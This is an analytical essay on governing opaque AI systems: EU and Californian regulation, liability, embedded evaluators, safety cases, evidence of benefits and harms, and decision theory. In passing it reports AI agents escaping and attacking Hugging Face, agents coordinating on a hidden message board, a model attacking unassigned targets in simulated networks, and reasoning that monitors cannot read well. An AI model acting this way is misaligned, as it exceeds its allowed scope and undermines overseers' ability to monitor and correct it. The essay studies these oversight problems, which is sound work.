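| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar published documents; the state receives incident reports within 72 hours |

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises AI providers' duties under EU law. All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Most must also document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. Publishing a model's weights can exempt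 its provider from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

If the documents don't settle whether a provider is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", which could plausibly include access to weights and activations. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September, after the summer's incidents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen, 2026).

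So far the Commission has mostly asked providers for information. Mätzler, who represents some of the providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Providers risk fines for misleading answers, so the requests have some force. But Hardwareluxx reported that, as of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

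It is also unclear whether the Act covers the attack on Hugging Face. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions, so some lawyers conclude that it doesn't apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't cover the testing phase, but said they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The dispute matters mainly for the unreleased research model, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already in public use. Even if the official is right, the regulator gains authority over a model only after it escapes, and has none over a risky model that stays inside the company.

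The postponed rules on high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, would let authorities inspect more. Until the rules apply, regulators depend on older laws for these uses. Tran expects companies to resist inspection by invoking trade secrets even after the rules apply, because Article 78 limits authorities to "strictly necessary" information and the Act doesn't define the phrase. This could delay investigations, but authorities must keep what they receive confidential, which weakens a company's excuse for refusing.

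California's SB 53 requires less than the EU rules, but it covers companies' internal use of their own models, which the EU rules may not. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. The law does not give the state a right to test the models, so the state sees only what the company concluded. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, and they may know about problems that the summaries leave out.

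SB 53 can also penalize a company for breaking its own published framework. This gives the company's promises some legal weight, but it also encourages vague promises, which are harder to break. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under SB 53 and documents how it follows the EU's code of practice. Using one document for both avoids duplication, but it also means that OpenAI has written much of the standard two governments will use to judge it.

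Courts may reveal more than either kind of filing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". American courts can order defendants to hand over internal documents, including ones that SB 53 doesn't require them to file. But lawsuits take a long time and happen only after something has gone wrong.

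### Who has to prove the defect?

Suppose an insulin pump controlled by a neural network gives a patient ten times the dose she needs, and she ends up in hospital. To win compensation under product liability law, she normally has to prove that the pump was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If the defect is in the network, even the manufacturer may be unable to find it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A patient who sues over an AI-controlled pump doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective.

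Disclosure may still leave the claimant with a mass of numbers that no expert can interpret. Article 10(4) of the directive then requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if proving them is excessively difficult for her, in particular because of technical complexity, and she shows that what she can't fully prove is at least likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. If the pump's records show a normal blood-sugar reading followed by a tenfold dose, she should have a good case without explaining how the network works. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that a nurse had changed the settings.

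Courts also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The first presumption ties liability to regulation, so when the EU postpones safety duties, injured people have fewer rule violations to cite.

The directive puts more of the burden of opacity on the company, which seems right, since the company chose to sell a product it couldn't fully explain. But a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. A developer might claim that nobody could have found one fault among a trillion parameters. I expect courts to be sceptical when ordinary testing could have exposed the behaviour, since a defect can be discoverable even if its mechanism isn't. The defence is more plausible for a failure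 that appears only in circumstances nobody thought to test, though better interpretability tools would make the defence harder to use.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover people who lose a loan or a job because of an unfair model. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of those claims by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. These claimants must rely mainly on national law and on anti-discrimination and data protection rules.

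### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. If the companies keep these promises, evaluators could learn more than any of the laws above guarantees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is too sensitive to publish, but that evaluators can examine it and publish their conclusions.

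Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risk, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

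OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models work against their developers (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, though he welcomes the programme overall.

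This falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought, was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until OpenAI fired him. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

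The rule on employee conversations seems the most worrying to me. Apollo can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The rule protects the company from rumours. But before the attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board while the leaders responsible for incidents didn't. An evaluator is most likely to discover a gap like that by talking to staff.

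Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also has too much say over who assesses it and what they see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's main complaints rest on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. Anthropic has a similar problem with Accenture, another of its evaluators. Anthropic pays for that work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from evaluators who think embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

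Even fully independent evaluators would still have too much material to review. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The Hugging Face investigation suggests he is right. Reading its 70,000 messages and files at one per minute, eight hours a day, would take one person 146 working days, and the three investigators had six days each. They gave much of the reading to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, described the agents' results as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Without better tools or many more people, embedded evaluators can examine selected questions well but can't vouch for a whole company.

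### Safety cases and the paperwork problem

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It could help a small team choose which questions to ask. British regulators made offshore oil operators write safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. This approach suits opaque systems because the evidence can come from tests, monitoring and security as well as from the model's internals.

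OpenAI has proposed moving towards safety cases for training frontier models, and says the outside assessments will complement them. Part of such a case might resemble the four claims that Apollo will examine, which Mowshowitz quotes: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

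The second and third claims, that people looked for subversion and found none, depend heavily on the fourth. Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is prone to subversion. If their checks would catch nine such models out of ten and never raise false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If the checks would catch only three out of ten, the chance is still about 7%. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than its predecessor's, which makes the fourth claim harder to support. Writing the argument out lets everyone see how much depends on that claim.

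A company can produce an impressive safety case for an unsafe system. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that mattered, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. An auditor who checked only that the document was complete could have approved it.

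An AI developer could likewise write a framework, hire an auditor to confirm that it followed the framework, and show the certificate to the regulator without anyone learning whether the model is dangerous. This objection is particularly strong against California's SB 813, as its sponsor put it forward in 2025. Under that version, private organisations would have certified AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Such a certificate should be good evidence that a model is safe, but competing certifiers have a reason to be lenient.

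Paperwork can matter even when nobody reads it closely at first, because a written claim gives courts and whistleblowers something to compare with the facts. Both SB 53 and the AI Act penalise certain false statements. Governments could also regulate the auditors. AB 1405, a California bill that the legislature did not pass in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help to expose dishonest auditors, but an honest auditor with poor access or poor tools could still certify a dangerous model.

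Regulators could also test auditors by planting flaws in a set of models and counting how many each firm finds with the access it would normally have. A low score would be a strong reason not to let a firm certify frontier models. A high score wouldn't prove that the firm is good enough, because planted flaws may be unusually easy to spot.

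## What evidence is there of large benefits and large harms?

Embedded evaluators and safety cases cost money and slow companies down. They are justified only if models can do serious damage, and if models can also do a great deal of good, holding them back means losing some of it. Measured results are a better guide to these benefits and harms than the big predictions AI companies and their critics make. Many of these results are evidence of both benefit and harm, because an ability that helps one person often helps another do harm.

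### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to an algebra problem open since the 1940s. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If most of these results hold up, a system whose workings nobody can explain will have produced a very large benefit.

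Mathematics is also where opacity should matter least, because a reader who can check every step of a proof doesn't need to know how its author thought of it. A computer can check the steps if someone translates the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

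The rest depend on human readers, who have only started checking them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two built on it. The company revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Engadget described the results as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians, but International Business Times Australia reports that the group hasn't endorsed them.

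Even a Lean check can mislead, because it verifies only what someone wrote in Lean, which may differ from what the paper claims. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code reflects a real solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result.

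A proof can also be correct but of little use. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If the paper is right, the colleague now knows that the statement is true but not why, so the black box problem can apply to an AI's output as well.

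OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. Knowing the failures would make it much easier to estimate how the model would do on a new problem, though it wouldn't affect whether a particular proof is valid.

### Biology, for cures and for weapons

The best-established scientific benefit is several years old and comes from Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, reports that its makers have released predictions for more than 200 million proteins and that over 3.3 million scientists have used them. Manyika is a senior Google executive, though he concedes that AI in science has also produced false claims and failures. The number of users is good evidence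 that biologists find the predictions useful, but it doesn't show how many treatments have come from them.

A more recent claim is harder to assess. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude agents had found the system with only high-level direction from scientists. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed short repeated stretches of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a known type of enzyme and one for an unknown protein. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody knows yet what the new system does, and other scientists hadn't reviewed the results when Anthropic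 announced them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had identified the enzyme.

Days later, a University of Copenhagen scientist said his team had been sharing its own research with Claude and that the finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic could search its records for those conversations, but even if they had ended up in Claude's training data, nobody could tell just by inspecting the weights whether they had influenced the agents. In a similar complaint from mathematics, experts told Scientific American that two of OpenAI's most exciting earlier results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A useful gene-editing tool would help patients whoever found it first, but the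 dispute makes the enzyme weak evidence, for now, of what AI can discover unaided.

AI that helps with laboratory work could also help someone who wants to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test of this risk in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models with their safety filters off, while the others could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

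The trial found no evidence that the models helped people finish, but so few people finished that it had little chance of detecting a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have shown it only about 36% of the time. The data are consistent with the group using models succeeding at anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the internet group's rate.

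The models looked more helpful on measures of partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The team broke four tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the group with models did better at 21 of them. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

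They warn against treating these figures as a worst case for frontier models. The 2025 models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and later models probably make fewer such mistakes. But both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, presumably because much of the difficulty lay in physical technique, and a better chatbot may not help as much with that. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so I'd put very little weight on the null result when judging them.

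### Finding flaws in software

AI that finds software flaws can help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. In August 2025, DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

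The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks were simulated, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already done something similar to a real company.

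It's hard to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders can scan their code before they release it, but they need to find and patch every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one they missed.

### Persuasion

The strongest experiments on persuasion are by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift, in points, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics:

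| Persuader | Shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give Save the Children any part of a real £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and the canvassers by about 7p.

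The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. One conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect, but the effects might accumulate in people who talk to chatbots every day. The participants were also paid to sit through the conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the first experiment, longer than most voters would give a campaign.

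The AI seems to win by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers limited how fast and how much it could write. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. This is worrying because a fraudster could use the same technique as an honest charity, but with invented facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich rivals, and that people could become better informed if the claims are accurate.

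### Code, productivity and jobs

In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their monthly output of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) within a year. They had roughly doubled it by April 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI tools. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept rising with use, doubling only after about nine months.

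This is among the largest gains measured in a real workplace. Earlier experiments found that AI made people 21 to 56% faster on isolated tasks, but one study found that it made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound because the company did not limit how much its staff could use the tools.

The extra code had to go through review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, automated tools soon reviewed more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, so there is no sign yet that quality fell. But the company now runs on code that fewer of its staff have read closely. People could read that code, unlike a network's weights, but it is opaque to the company until someone does. Reviewing AI-written code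 also seems to take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

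The clearest warning about jobs concerns people starting their careers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", does not describe a collapse in employment. AI may not explain the whole gap, since the exposed occupations include software jobs, where employers could have cut hiring for other reasons. Still, a company whose AI tools do the simpler work has less reason to hire beginners, and it may later have too few experienced reviewers.

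### Harms that a fully understood model could still cause

Even if interpretability succeeded completely and developers could explain everything their models did, a campaign could still flood voters with misleading claims, a criminal could ask a model to break into a hospital's computers, and an employer could stop hiring graduates. In each case, the model does what somebody wants it to do. Better understanding might even speed up job losses, because employers would trust a well-understood model with more of their staff's work.

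Other harms arise because nobody can predict what a model will do. In the British tests, for example, models carried out attacks that nobody had requested. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a model with the wrong goals could also use its persuasive skill on the people who audit it. If developers could find such goals in the weights, they could act before the model attacked or persuaded anyone.

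Opacity makes biological misuse harder to prevent, but is not its cause. An attacker doesn't need the model to be opaque. But safety training may only hide dangerous knowledge, and better interpretability might let a developer find and delete it.

### How soon larger effects might come

Developers have already replaced many of the models behind these results, so the speed of improvement matters a lot. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

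Over two years, the length of task a model can do would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months and 64-fold if it doubled every four months. A model that can now do one day's work would be able to do about two working weeks' worth on the slower trend and about three months' worth on the faster one.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait for AI that outperforms professionals across occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Both dates assume that it arrives this century. The strict definition requires AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute says recent test results suggest that the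 median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, considers a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030.

These forecasts conflict less than the dates suggest, because they measure different things. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with a clear test of success, and many jobs have few tasks like that. A forecaster could accept the four-month doubling time and still expect most professions to change slowly. Even at the software company, where the tools suited the work and staff could use as much AI as they liked, code output took ten months to double, and human review did not keep up.

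## Is it right to prepare for both good and bad outcomes?

Governments have to set policy before anyone knows which of these forecasts is right. Many people conclude that societies should get ready for large benefits and large harms at the same time. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can yet work out from a model's internals how it will behave in new situations.
2. The evidence supports both large benefits and large harms.
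3. Some preparations take longer than the warning will last.
4. Some measures help whichever outcome arrives.
5. So societies should start on those measures now.

### What follows from not understanding a model

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei uses the comparison of a watch to explain what interpretability might add to testing. A watch can tick normally even though a worn part will stop it next month, but someone who opens it may see the wear. Similarly, someone who understood a model's internals could deduce what it would do in a situation that testers cannot stage. Nobody can make such deductions for a frontier model yet, and predictions from its past behaviour are least reliable in new situations.

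Ignorance alone doesn't favour either outcome. If "we don't understand it, so it might destroy us" is a good argument, so is "we don't understand it, so it might cure every disease". Calling the outcomes equally likely doesn't help, because the probability of a bad outcome then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. It is 50% if they are "good" and "bad", but 33% if we add "mixed", even though we have learned nothing new about AI.

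The case for preparing needs evidence about the stakes as well as evidence that a system is opaque. A chess program can be as opaque as a language model, but the worst it can do is lose a game. The stakes depend on what a system can do, what it is connected to and how many people rely on it. Once there is evidence that a system could do serious damage, opacity makes the problem worse, because nobody can rule out the damage by inspecting the system.

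The measured results on software flaws, persuasion and scientific work support large effects, both good and bad. They don't establish extremes such as an end to most disease or the loss of human control, which people predict by extrapolating. They also suggest that good and bad outcomes will arrive together.

### Is there time to wait?

Some preparations take years, while a warning may come only months before the harm. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. OpenAI's staff first saw an agent using an improvised message board about two months before agents attacked Hugging Face.

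Some preparations can wait. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, observes that AI progress doesn't usually come in large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power grow steadily. The plan therefore leaves some risks until there is more evidence about the abilities behind them, though it acknowledges that progress may speed up. Switching off a dangerous service takes minutes if someone has already decided who may do it. Laws, trained inspectors and basic research take years, so the argument about time applies mainly to them.

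Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, think the chance to understand AI may be running out. In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, they warned that without sustained effort people may come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*).

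TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* sets out Horvitz and West's reasons. AI systems increasingly help to design other AI systems, which can improve performance while people understand less about how the results were achieved. AI agents that communicate with each other may drift away from language people can follow. An assistant that someone uses for years could learn her fears and her need to belong, while she understands it less and less. Horvitz and West also worry that people will gradually stop wanting to understand. Even partial understanding can help people catch a risk before it becomes hard to undo, so they don't demand complete understanding.

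Horvitz and West's editorial is a warning based on reasoning rather than measurement, and the evidence so far is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's, as they would expect. But investigators could read the messages that the agents in the Hugging Face attack sent one another, and neurons in larger models may be easier to recognise. If Horvitz and West are right, the time for interpretability research is limited, so it should be among the preparations that start early.

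### A decision table

Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether preparing is worthwhile, so the payoffs below are invented to show what the answer depends on. "Restrict only" means giving up most of the benefits to avoid most of the harm, and "prepare for both" means pursuing the benefits while using some of them for protection.

| Policy | If things go well | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|
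| Pursue benefits only | 100 | −200 |
| Restrict only | 20 | −20 |
| Prepare for both | 85 | −40 |

If p is the chance that things go badly, each policy's expected value, or average payoff weighted by probability, is:

```
pursue benefits only:  100(1 - p) - 200p  =  100 - 300p
restrict only:          20(1 - p) -  20p  =   20 -  40p
prepare for both:       85(1 - p) -  40p  =   85 - 125p
```

Preparing beats pursuing benefits only when the risk p is above about 9% (175p > 15), and restricting beats preparing when p is above about 76% (85p > 65). People who put the risk at 10% and people who put it at 70% should therefore both prepare.

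Policies can also be compared without probabilities by their regret, which is the gap between what a policy delivers and what the best policy would have delivered in the same circumstances. If things go badly, pursuing only benefits yields −200 when restriction would have yielded −20, a regret of 180. The largest regret from restricting is 80, when things go well, and the largest from preparing is 20. A person who wants to minimize her largest possible regret should therefore prepare.

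But someone who cares only about the worst case should restrict, because a worst outcome of −20 is better than one of −40. Preparing does better on regret, and on expected value over a wide range, but not on every reasonable rule.

### When preparing is the wrong choice

These results depend heavily on the −40, which assumes that preparation prevents most of the damage. If it prevents none, the payoffs for preparing are 85 and −200. Pursuing benefits only is then better when things go well and no worse when they go badly, so preparing is never the best choice. With the other payoffs unchanged, preparation has to reduce the loss from 200 to about 166, or by roughly a sixth, before there is any probability at which it is the best policy.

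Some preparations won't meet even that low bar. Amodei warns of "safety theater", meaning required tests that take time without making anyone safer. Preparing can also reduce the benefit by more than the 15 points assumed in the table. If it reduced the benefit by 40 points, it would be the best policy only when the chance of a bad outcome was between 20% and about 67%.

Suppose instead that the bad outcome is a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000 points, and that preparation can't reduce it. If restriction still limits the loss to 20, it does better than preparing whenever the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.65%. Its largest regret is still 80, while the largest regret for each of the other two policies is 9,980. Someone who accepts these inputs can favour restriction even if they think catastrophe is unlikely.

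The same arithmetic shows why people distrust such calculations. If the loss from the catastrophe is set at a million points, the threshold falls to about 0.0065%. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is above or below that, so the recommendation depends almost entirely on the assumed size of the loss.

More seriously, the table treats the chance of a bad outcome as fixed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI systems, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". With the original payoffs and a 10% risk, preparing is worth 72.5, only slightly more than the 70 from pursuing benefits alone. If preparing also halves the risk to 5%, its value rises to 78.75. But preparing could raise the chance of a bad outcome if it made developers feel safe enough to take bigger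 risks.

### The value of learning before deciding

The table also assumes that the choice is made only once, but a government can sometimes wait, learn more and then decide. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out what this option is worth when one of the choices can't be undone. Their example was a piece of wilderness that someone wants to develop. The owners can preserve it now and still develop it later, but they can't get the wilderness back once it's developed. Preserving it has extra value because it lets them use what they learn in the meantime.

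The OECD defines quasi-option value, a term from economics, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delaying can have this value even for people who don't dislike risk.

Suppose the chance of a bad outcome is 30%, and a government must either allow a system that it can't later withdraw or restrict it. With the table's payoffs, allowing it now is worth 10 points and restricting it is worth 8. Waiting a year would reduce the payoff from a good outcome from 100 to 90. The value of waiting depends on what the year teaches:

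| What the government learns in the year | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| It recognises a bad system half the time, with no false alarms | 30 |
| It learns for certain which outcome is coming | 57 |

If the government learns for certain during the year whether the system is good or bad, it allows the system 70% of the time for 90 points and restricts it 30% of the time for −20, which averages 57. The quasi-option value is 57 minus 8, or 49. If the government learns nothing, it would have done slightly better to go ahead at once. If its tests miss half the bad systems, waiting is worth less than the 47.5 points that preparing for both outcomes would give at the same risk.

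The value of a delay therefore depends on the research people do during it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment, the work of making models act as people intend. His argument for slowing down is sound if alignment research advances quickly enough in that time, which is hard to predict.

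Irreversibility can also count against restriction. The OECD notes in its guidance that a policy's costs may be irreversible too, as when money is spent on equipment with only one use, such as fishing boats. If a patient dies because a treatment arrived a year late, that loss is also irreversible. Irreversibility can favor restriction when a company is deciding whether to release a model's weights, because it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, though it can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. Quasi-option value therefore supports extra caution about specific irreversible steps much more than it supports caution about AI in general.

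### Acting too early and acting too late

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects most new technologies. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended keeping decisions easy to correct, and Arrow and Fisher's reasoning implies something similar.

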